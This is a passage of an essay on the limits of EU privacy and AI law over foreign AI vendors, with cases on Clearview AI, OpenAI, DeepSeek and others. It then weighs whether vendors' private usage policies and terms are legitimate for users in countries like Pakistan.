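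A country without a privacy statute could borrow the idea. Its government could publish clauses on human review and disclosure, enforceable by loan applicants, and ask banks to include them in their contracts with software suppliers. This would be weaker than the European system, where companies use the clauses because the GDPR would otherwise often prohibit the data transfer. A Pakistani bank would need some other reason to sign, such as pressure from the central bank.

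### The 4% ceiling

The GDPR's highest fines apply to breaches of its basic principles, people's rights and the data-transfer rules. They are capped at €20 million or 4% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous year, whichever is higher. A vendor with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €800 million. A start-up with a turnover of €50 million could be fined up to €20 million, or 40% of its turnover. The 4% limit is the higher one only for companies with a turnover above €500 million. For lesser breaches, such as failing to report a data leak to the regulator, both limits are half as high.

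The larger vendor risks much less under its own terms than under the GDPR. If its liability cap were €200 per subscriber, four million subscribers would each have to win the maximum for it to owe €800 million. But a GDPR fine goes to the state, so the teacher would still have to claim her lost wages separately.

Regulators rarely impose fines close to the maximum of 4% of worldwide revenue. In November 2026, Italy's data protection authority fined Meta €805 million, which was about 0.47% of the company's worldwide revenue according to Teraz.sk's *Taliansky úrad na ochranu údajov udelil firme Meta pokutu 805 miliónov* (2026). That is less than an eighth of the maximum. At the same percentage, the vendor with €20 billion in revenue would be fined €94 million.

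Collecting the money can take even longer than imposing the fine. Ireland supervises many of the largest technology companies because they have their European headquarters there. Its Data Protection Commission has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines, but companies have paid barely €20 million, less than 0.5% of that, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). An Irish court has to confirm each fine before it becomes payable, and companies can contest the larger fines in court for years.

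Only 1.3% of GDPR cases between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine, according to EDPB figures cited by PPC Land. In 2025 Portugal's regulator opened 3,201 cases and imposed two fines, totalling €47,000. These figures leave out companies that obeyed the law to avoid trouble and regulators' orders that carried no fine, but they show that even a rich country with a detailed statute can struggle to enforce it, and Pakistan would probably find it harder.

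### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, a New York company, has tested how far the GDPR applies when a company refuses to cooperate. It collects photos of faces from websites and social media and lets customers, mainly police forces and other government agencies, search them by face. The Austrian privacy group noyb says the company claims to have collected more than 60 billion photos. Clearview has no office in the EU, so regulators there apply the GDPR to it under the part of Article 3(2) that covers monitoring people's behaviour.

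France and Italy each fined Clearview €20 million. In May 2024 the Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million and issued four orders that would effectively end its operations in the EU (Library of Congress' *Face-Recognition Company Clearview AI Fined for Violating EU’s General Data Protection Regulation* (2024)). Clearview responded that it had no premises or customers in the EU and did nothing else that would bring it under the GDPR (Claims Journal's *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog* (2024)).

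Clearview doesn't appear to have paid. Fortune (2024) reports that France fined the company again in May 2023 because it hadn't paid the first fine. According to Biometric Update, the Italian fine was still unpaid in mid-2025 and Italians' photos were still on Clearview's servers, although an Italian official had been working with American authorities to notify the company formally. A judge in Lahore would have the same trouble collecting from OpenAI as European regulators have with Clearview.

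The most detailed ruling on the GDPR's reach in this dispute comes from the United Kingdom, which kept its own version of the law after leaving the EU. The British regulator, the Information Commissioner, fined Clearview £7.5 million in May 2022. A tribunal found that the Commissioner had no jurisdiction, partly because Clearview served foreign law enforcement. A higher tribunal disagreed in October 2025, holding that Clearview's activities related to monitoring people in the UK and that serving foreign police didn't exempt a private company (ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025)).

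Clearview appealed again, and the Court of Appeal scheduled the hearing for 19 to 21 October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports that Clearview argued that its technology doesn't monitor behaviour and that an order to delete the data could end its business. The higher tribunal has sent the case back to the first tribunal to decide whether the fine was justified, so Clearview is unlikely to pay soon even if the Commissioner wins the appeal.

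The campaign group noyb therefore turned to criminal law in October 2025, filing a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers, who could in theory go to prison (Reuters, *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations*, 2025). That threat might work better than another fine, because managers may want to travel to Europe even if their company keeps no money there.

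Clearview was more willing to settle in the United States, where the law was less strict than in Europe but a court had power over the company. In June 2024 it agreed to settle an Illinois lawsuit over the same database, without admitting liability. Lawyers thought the settlement could be worth more than $50 million.

None of the European cases would help someone in Lahore whose photo is in Clearview's database. Clearview has no establishment in the EU, and the GDPR's rule on monitoring covers only what people do within the EU.

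### Italy against OpenAI and DeepSeek

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was the first in the West to act against a large chatbot. On 20 March 2023, a fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other users' conversations. Ten days later, the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. Any national regulator in the EU could have intervened, because OpenAI had no EU establishment at the time. OpenAI suspended ChatGPT in Italy, gave users more information and a way to opt out of training, and restored access within weeks.

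The investigation continued, and in November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. It alleged, among other things, that OpenAI had no valid legal basis for training on personal data, had failed to report the leak and had no proper age checks. It also ordered OpenAI to pay for a six-month information campaign in the Italian media.

On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. The court relied on the GDPR's "one-stop shop" rule, under which a company that operates across the EU deals mainly with the regulator in the country of its main EU establishment. OpenAI had set up an Irish company four days after the leak. The Irish regulator recognised it as OpenAI's EU establishment in February 2024, but the Garante continued its case for another nine months.

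The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended before Ireland took over. The court rejected this because a regulator's jurisdiction would then depend on the kind of breach, which nobody could know before examining the case. Instead, it followed an EDPB opinion that any case without a final decision moves to the new lead regulator, as ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) explains. Other national regulators had already sent their OpenAI files to Ireland.

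The allegations are therefore still open, and the Irish regulator can take them up. The ruling means that a vendor under investigation can sometimes change its regulator by opening an office elsewhere in the EU before the decision is final, though the court did not find that OpenAI had opened its Irish office to escape the Garante. It is harder for customers to move a dispute with Anthropic out of California.

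On 28 January 2025 the Garante asked the Chinese vendor DeepSeek what data it collected and where it stored the data. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had never entered the Italian market, had removed its app from Italian app stores, and wasn't subject to the GDPR. The Garante found that existing users in Italy could still log in through the website. In its *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), the Garante concluded that this was enough to show that DeepSeek offered a service to people in the EU, and ordered the company to stop processing their data at once.

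The order was still in force a year later, according to *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026). By then DeepSeek had added a supplement for Europeans to its privacy policy. In May 2025 it appointed a representative in the EU, a week after Greece's regulator ordered it to. Berlin's regulator went further in June 2025 and asked Apple and Google to consider removing the app in Germany. The regulator was relying on private companies to enforce a rule, much as OpenAI enforces one when it bans a scammer.

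South Korea got much quicker results. DeepSeek admitted to the Korean regulator that it had overlooked the country's privacy law, withdrew its app voluntarily and brought it back ten weeks later with age checks, a Korean privacy policy and a way to opt out of training. Christakis and Raj suggest that DeepSeek valued the Korean market more than any single European one. They also note that the regulator was known for tough enforcement and had ordered the destruction of AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data. A single country can therefore do better than the EU if it has a capable regulator and customers the vendor wants to keep.

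The GDPR works best against companies that have something to lose in Europe. OpenAI met the Garante's early demands because it wanted Italian users back. DeepSeek resisted at first and then made some changes. Clearview had no European customers to lose. Smaller vendors may find it easier to pay than to fight. In July 2026 Italy fined the American company behind Character.AI €158,000, partly because it had been slow to name an EU representative (Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *sanzione Garante Privacy per Character.AI, criticita' protezione dati e minori*).

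### How far the AI Act reaches

The EU's AI Act also applies to foreign companies. Article 2 covers vendors anywhere that supply AI systems or models in the EU, organisations in the EU that use AI systems, and foreign companies whose systems produce output for use in the EU. If the Karachi firm scored borrowers for the bank in Berlin, it would be subject to the Act, which treats credit scoring as high-risk, but the duties for such systems have been postponed until December 2027. The Act has no close equivalent of the GDPR's Article 3(1) for exports. A French company that supplied a scoring system only to lenders in Pakistan would probably have no duties to their applicants under the Act.

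### The Brussels effect

European rules can also spread to places where they have no legal force. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the "Brussels effect" in 2012. A company may follow EU rules everywhere because one worldwide product is cheaper than several regional ones, or a foreign legislature may copy the rules into its own statutes.

Many countries' privacy statutes borrow from European law, as does Pakistan's draft bill. Other governments have also copied the idea of standard clauses. Brazil's regulator, for example, issued its own in 2024. But copying can take years, and a draft like Pakistan's gives nobody any rights.

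The evidence on company practice is more mixed. OpenAI introduced its opt-out from training during its dispute with the Italian regulator. The teacher in Lahore can now opt out too, so she may owe her most useful privacy setting to that regulator. Anthropic's and OpenAI's bans on certain kinds of biometric surveillance closely follow the AI Act, and both companies apply them in Pakistan.

DeepSeek is the strongest counterexample. In the nine months after it released its R1 model, its downloads rose 960% worldwide, while European regulators were investigating or restricting it. Christakis and Raj cite Microsoft research that put DeepSeek's market share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 43% in Russia and between 11% and 18% in parts of Africa. They conclude that a company can grow very large by serving the rest of the world and treating Western markets as optional. An American vendor that earns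 a large share of its income in Europe can't easily do that.

A vendor can also respond to strict rules by launching later in Europe, so users elsewhere get the product first, without European protections. According to Euronews' *Le norme sulla privacy frenano il lancio degli LLM in Europa* (2026), a study found that EU data protection rules slow the launch of language models there.

The EU may also lead other countries to weaken their rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to make it easier for companies to justify training AI on personal data without consent. If the EU adopts that change, countries that copied the original GDPR would have stricter rules on training than the EU, and vendors could press them to make the same change.

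### European terms for Europeans

Vendors generally don't extend their European terms to users elsewhere. OpenAI's separate European terms preserve users' mandatory consumer rights and access to local courts, while its terms for users in Pakistan send disputes to arbitration. Anthropic uses one set of consumer terms with exceptions for particular countries.

DeepSeek's privacy terms depend on where its users live. By early 2026 it had added one supplement to its privacy policy for Europe and another for South Korea, but neither covered users in Pakistan. Koreans could opt out of having their data used for training, but according to Christakis and Raj, the European supplement still didn't offer that option.

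Usage policies vary much less by region, and OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a single one for the whole world.

Cost probably explains the difference. Writing and enforcing a separate list of bans for each country would take a vendor more work than using one list, and a ban gives users no claim against the vendor. Rights cost more because the vendor has to answer requests. If a million people in Pakistan could ask for copies of their data and 1% did so each year, it would have 10,000 requests to answer. The vendor can avoid that cost by adding a sentence that limits the right to people in Europe, which is far easier than training a separate model for them.

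## Whether private rules of this kind are legitimate

Anthropic and OpenAI set rules for people in Pakistan, although nobody there elected them. Whether they have any right to do so involves two questions: whether people in fact accept a vendor's authority, and whether they have good reason to. The answers can differ, because people sometimes accept bad rulers and reject fair ones.

### Acceptance and good reasons

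The legal scholar Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, defines legitimacy as a widespread belief, among those subject to a power, that its use is rightful. A product can work well and still lack legitimacy. Social media made it much easier to publish and organise, yet many people still asked why a handful of companies should decide what others may say.

Abiri relies partly on the psychologist Tom Tyler, who found that people accept decisions more readily, even unfavorable ones, if they get a hearing, respectful and neutral treatment, and an explanation they can follow. Abiri also cites a study in which people in China saw policies as more legitimate when the policies took legal form, even without independent courts or guaranteed rights. This was also true of online censorship, although legal form had a smaller effect than fair treatment.

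That finding is a good reason not to judge legitimacy by acceptance alone. If tidy rules make censorship more acceptable, a vendor could win acceptance with a well-organised policy that it rarely follows. And the loan applicant in Lahore can't accept or reject Anthropic's authority, because she doesn't know that Anthropic has any.

On the second question, many scholars start with the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), Fuller argued that rules should be general, public, clear, consistent with one another, possible to obey and reasonably stable. They should apply only to future conduct, and officials should enforce them as written. Fuller defined law as "the enterprise of subjecting human conduct to the governance of rules", which also covers the rules of a club or a university, so his criteria apply fairly easily to a vendor. Their weakness is that they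 mostly concern form, and a cruel rule can be public, clear and stable. The British philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that even poisoners have principles for doing their work well.

In *Digital Constitutionalism* (2018), the Australian legal scholar Nicolas Suzor adapted rule-of-law ideas to social media. He asked whether platforms govern openly and equally, with consent, some stability and fair enforcement. He read the terms of service of 14 platforms and found that they did badly. Consent matters more in Suzor's test than in Fuller's list, and most vendors would mention it first in their own defence.

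### The case for vendors' rules

Hardly any account holders have read the terms they agreed to. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) cites a 2014 study in which only 0.2% of internet users clicked through to a site's terms. In a later experiment by Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch, 543 students joined a fictitious social network whose terms required them to hand over their first-born child as payment, and 98% missed this and similar clauses. Companies don't always read their terms closely either. Newman and Sawicki found that Adept AI had published terms governed by the laws of "[State/Country]", apparently because nobody had filled in the template.

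Users also agree in advance to changes they haven't seen. Newman and Sawicki examined the terms of 86 generative AI tools and found that 96.5% let one side change the contract without the other's consent, and 88.4% expressly gave that power only to the provider. More than half required no meaningful notice, and some providers promised only to change the date at the top of the page.

Terms aren't necessarily unfair because people haven't read them. Most people haven't read the safety rules for a lift either, but they rely on it because an inspector has checked it. Consent is a better justification in the case of the Karachi firm, which can pay a lawyer to read Anthropic's terms before it builds an app on Claude. It doesn't apply to the applicant, who hasn't agreed to anything.

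Vendors also know more than legislators about how people misuse their models. Anthropic based parts of its 2026 policy on the influence operations, weapons development and surveillance it had seen over the past year, and no parliament has its records of them. But Anthropic can't see from those records what happens to a family in Lahore after a lender refuses a loan. Its knowledge is a strong reason for legislators to consult it, but a weaker one to let it decide alone.

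Private rules have the advantage of speed. The GDPR began to apply more than six years after the European Commission proposed it, while Anthropic has published five versions of its usage policy in just over three years. But vendors can remove protections as quickly as they add them.

In theory, users who dislike a vendor's rules can leave. Terms do vary on arbitration, which Newman and Sawicki found in 51% of their sample of AI tools, compared with 66% in an earlier study of online terms in other industries. But switching would do little for a user who wants a warranty or broader rights to damages, since the terms of 97.7% of the tools disclaimed warranties and those of 96.5% excluded some kinds of damages.

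Customers' freedom to switch vendors can also hurt the people affected by their use of AI. A vendor with a weaker rule on human review has an advantage in competing for customers like the lender in Lahore, because the lender, not the applicant, chooses the model.

The remaining argument for private rules is that some rule is better than none, which is hard to dispute in Pakistan. Without Anthropic's and OpenAI's bans on tracking people, a local company could use their models for surveillance that no privacy statute forbids. OpenAI says its rules are "no substitute for legal requirements", but that caveat is of little help where those requirements don't exist.

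Still, using vendors' terms as a stopgap can delay better rules. Writing about the United States, Newman and Sawicki worry that arbitration clauses, damages caps and similar terms keep disputes out of open court, so judges write fewer opinions about AI and legislators learn less about what has gone wrong. In Pakistan, where parliament has left a data protection bill waiting since 2023, vendors' terms are probably not the main cause of the delay.

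### The case against, with replies

A few companies in one country write most of these rules for everyone else. Of the 86 sets of terms that Newman and Sawicki read, 36 are governed by California law. Only two use the law of the user's home, and one, Microsoft Copilot's, does so for users in the United States. The teacher in Lahore cannot vote for the legislators who make California law and has no seat on the board of a vendor that writes the terms.

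Scholars from countries that lacked a data protection statute have made related criticisms, though not about usage policies in particular. In *AI and the Global South*, written before India passed its data protection act, the Indian legal scholar Chinmayi Arun argued that bias, exclusion and bad design are more dangerous for people who can't turn to human rights law or institutions that provide remedies. On this view, a rule on loan decisions that works tolerably in California, where an applicant can also sue under anti-discrimination law, may fail in a country where it is the only protection.

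Abeba Birhane, an Ethiopian cognitive scientist, published *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* in 2020, four years before Ethiopia adopted a data protection law. She compared Western technology companies to colonial powers, except that the companies pursue corporate aims instead of governmental ones. She argued that imported AI holds back local products and leaves Africa dependent on Western software. Vendors' bans on training other models with their output fit this criticism well, because a university that can't use Claude's answers to train an Urdu chatbot has one fewer way to stop depending on Claude.

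One reply is that some of the vendors' best rules on surveillance closely follow EU law, which Pakistanis had no vote on either. Pakistan's parliament can also still pass its own rules, which would override a vendor's terms within the country. Both points are fair, and they suggest that it is less of a problem that foreigners wrote the rules than that Pakistanis have no local way to object to them.

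A second objection is that vendors have mixed motives. The same terms can protect children, restrict spying and stop customers from competing with the vendor, and the vendor decides how much weight each aim gets. Commercial interest can produce good rules, since a company known for helping stalkers would lose customers. A vendor may also keep rules that lose it business, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it gave up military business rather than drop its last two restrictions. But a loan applicant can't know in advance whether a vendor would give up business to protect her.

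Vendors also combine roles that constitutions usually separate. Anthropic writes its usage policy, and one team there looks for breaches, imposes the penalty and hears the appeal. Anthropic could reply that any shop may turn away a customer, that losing an account isn't like going to prison, and that it has to stop an attack within minutes. These arguments are convincing for a scammer's account but less so for the Karachi firm, whose 20 customers could lose their loan software because of a mistake.

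Some public agencies, such as the US Federal Trade Commission, also investigate cases and then judge them, but a company that loses before the FTC can appeal to a federal court. A customer banned by an AI vendor can also sue, but mostly under terms the vendor wrote.

### How the policies have changed since 2023

The policies' revision history gives some idea of how well vendors meet the rule-of-law criteria. Rijo lists the effective dates of Anthropic's five versions: 15 September 2023, 6 June 2024, 26 June 2024, 15 September 2025 and 12 November 2026. The average gap is about nine and a half months, but the third version followed the second by only 20 days. The table covers Anthropic's last two revisions and two of OpenAI's.

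| Revision | Notice before it took effect | Some of the main changes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | None | Dropped its ban on military use, but kept a ban on weapons |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | One month | Addressed the risks of AI agents and revised its political rules |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | 35 days | Dropped its ban on personalised vote targeting and added rules on fake accounts and websites |
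| OpenAI, November 2026 | 30 days | Began requiring approval for services that give others direct access to its models |

OpenAI's first revision in the table is the worst of the four by Fuller's standards. Until 10 January 2024, its policy banned "military and warfare" uses along with weapons development. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported that OpenAI deleted the phrase that day without an announcement. Palazzolo's *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You* says that few people noticed until that article came out two days later, and that the change could open up a lucrative market.

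OpenAI's reasons changed too. OpenAI wrote in its changelog, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology*, that it had updated the page "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance". After The Intercept asked about the change, a spokesperson added that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, including cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. He declined to say whether the remaining ban on harming people covered all military use, so the new text was less clear than the old one on that point.

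Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had written with OpenAI researchers about the risks of military use, told The Intercept that the old policy clearly ruled out warfare, while the new one emphasised flexibility and compliance with the law. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, thought the new policy would let OpenAI support military operations as long as it didn't develop weapons, narrowly defined. Both were largely right, as by 2026 OpenAI had agreed to let the US military use its models for all lawful purposes.

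The deletion is partly defensible, though. Read literally, the old rule might have stopped an army from using ChatGPT for paperwork, which some US military staff already seemed to be doing. In 2023 OpenAI also refused to tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the rule. Fuller wanted officials to apply rules as written, and a company that doesn't intend to do that is more honest if it deletes the rule, although OpenAI should have announced the deletion beforehand.

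Notice has improved since then. Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks* reported the 2025 revision a month before it took effect, and Anthropic now offers to email people when it changes its usage policy or commercial terms. OpenAI published its latest revision on 21 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access*. The new approval rule applies to companies that resell direct access to models, not to apps that only build a model into their own features. A reseller in Lahore would have had 30 days to apply or change its business.

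Anthropic's change to its political rules is harder to judge. The 2025 version prohibited "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data", and the 2026 version doesn't. Anthropic presented most of the 2026 update as clarifying existing rules, but removing a ban is a substantive change. Rijo stressed the missing ban, while Shanklin (2026), in *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'*, described the company as tightening its election policy ahead of the US midterms. Both reporters are partly right, because Anthropic strengthened its rules on deception and relaxed those on honest persuasion.

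The new version of Anthropic's policy took effect nine days after the US midterms, so the old ban covered the whole campaign and American voters had settled rules for that election. Pakistan's next general election is due by early 2029. Anthropic says it has refined its political rules in every version, so a Pakistani party can't count on the current ones still applying then.

The rest of the 2026 revision also loosened some rules and tightened others. Anthropic no longer requires human review and an AI label for automatically generated content, such as news articles, published to outside audiences. It added a ban on manipulating the sources that search engines and chatbots draw on. The number of sections of outright bans rose from 14 to 15, but that count is a poor measure of whether the policy as a whole became stricter.

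Both companies now do fairly well on publicity and advance notice. They do worse on Fuller's requirement that rules be general, because they grant exceptions to some governments and partners without publishing a full list. Outsiders see totals and selected cases instead of reasoned decisions, so they can't easily tell whether the companies enforce their rules as written. The people who had a say were mainly customers. Anthropic credits customer feedback for some of its changes, but the voters whom a campaign might now target are affected whether or not they use Claude.

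### Outside review and public input

Meta's Oversight Board is the best-known attempt to add independent review of a platform's decisions. It hears appeals about posts on Facebook and Instagram, publishes reasoned decisions, and can overrule Meta on individual posts. One of its first members was Nighat Dad, a lawyer who founded the Digital Rights Foundation in Lahore, so at least one person from a country without a privacy statute has had a formal role in reviewing a platform's rules.

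Abiri thinks appeals bodies can make a company's decisions less arbitrary but can't justify the company's having so much power in the first place. They also depend on the company for information and cooperation. Abiri would therefore want reviewers whose jurisdiction the company can't limit, who have guaranteed access to the records, and whose decisions visibly change outcomes. Without these conditions, an appeals body may mainly help the company look fair.

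An AI version of the board would face a problem of scale. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, while the Oversight Board decides only a small number of cases each year. The AI version could still review a random sample of bans and publish the error rate. To help the loan applicant, it would also have to hear complaints from people without an account.

OpenAI has shown that it can let outsiders inspect its work. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes giving four organisations a role in evaluating the company's models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring, with rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. No comparable outside review seems to exist for decisions about users, although checking a sample of bans should be easier than evaluating a frontier model.

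Public consultation would address the problem earlier. Both vendors now leave about a month between publishing a policy and applying it, but by then the text is final. They could instead publish a draft, invite comments in several languages, and say which ones they rejected. Anthropic has consulted selected groups on related questions. Its *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) mentions outside organisations helping to review how Claude handles politics and free expression. In 2023 the company also asked roughly 1,000 Americans to help draft principles for training a model, but the experiment did not include people from other countries.

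Abiri proposes a more ambitious version, in which a public body adopts the rules for a model, regularly revises them and publishes its reasons. A vendor could follow one basic set of rules worldwide and add local ones for each country. This would give Pakistanis a say if their government really consulted them. If it didn't, the local rules could require the model to censor the government's critics. Abiri accepts that consultation is only ceremonial without credible representation.

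The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, are more useful for people who aren't customers. Under them, companies should respect human rights wherever they operate, even if the local government doesn't protect those rights. They should look for harm their business may cause or contribute to, consult the people at risk, act on what they find, check whether their actions worked, and report the results.

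To follow the principles in its rule on loan decisions, Anthropic would have to find out how lenders in countries like Pakistan use Claude and talk to borrowers or groups that represent them. If it learned that loan officers approve every score without reading it, it would have to change something. The principles also call for complaint procedures that affected people can use. But the principles aren't binding, so a vendor can endorse them and do very little.

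### Replacing private rules with statutes

Henderson and Lemley would rather see the acceptable uses of AI set by statute than by "private fiat". They see good reasons not to enforce many vendor terms, because the terms discourage honest research, restrict competition and create something like copyright where none should exist. They admit that not enforcing them would leave vendors with fewer ways to prevent misuse.

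Newman and Sawicki focus on terms that take away users' rights. They doubt that clearer notices would help, citing Tess Wilkinson-Ryan's finding that people who see an unenforceable term become more likely to believe it is enforceable. They would void some one-sided terms and consider fining companies that keep using them. Voiding alone may not be enough. California has refused to enforce most noncompete agreements since 1872, yet employers there kept putting them in contracts and workers kept taking them seriously.

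An advantage of this approach is that a legislature can choose which terms to override. Pakistan, for example, could void the $100 liability cap and the requirement to sue in San Francisco but leave the vendors' bans on surveillance in place.

Woods is less enthusiastic about sweeping legislation, at least in the United States. He thinks it is too early to know the right rules, and that Congress is too divided and too open to industry influence to write them. He prefers review by the courts, although he calls it an "ugly, second-best solution".

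Elected legislatures can also pass laws that protect people less than a vendor's terms do. In January 2025 Pakistan's parliament amended its electronic crimes act to punish the spread of false information with up to three years in prison, and journalists protested that the government would use it against them. Anthropic's policy forbids customers to use Claude to pick out content for a government to censor, so this foreign company's rule may protect a reporter in Lahore more than the new statute does.
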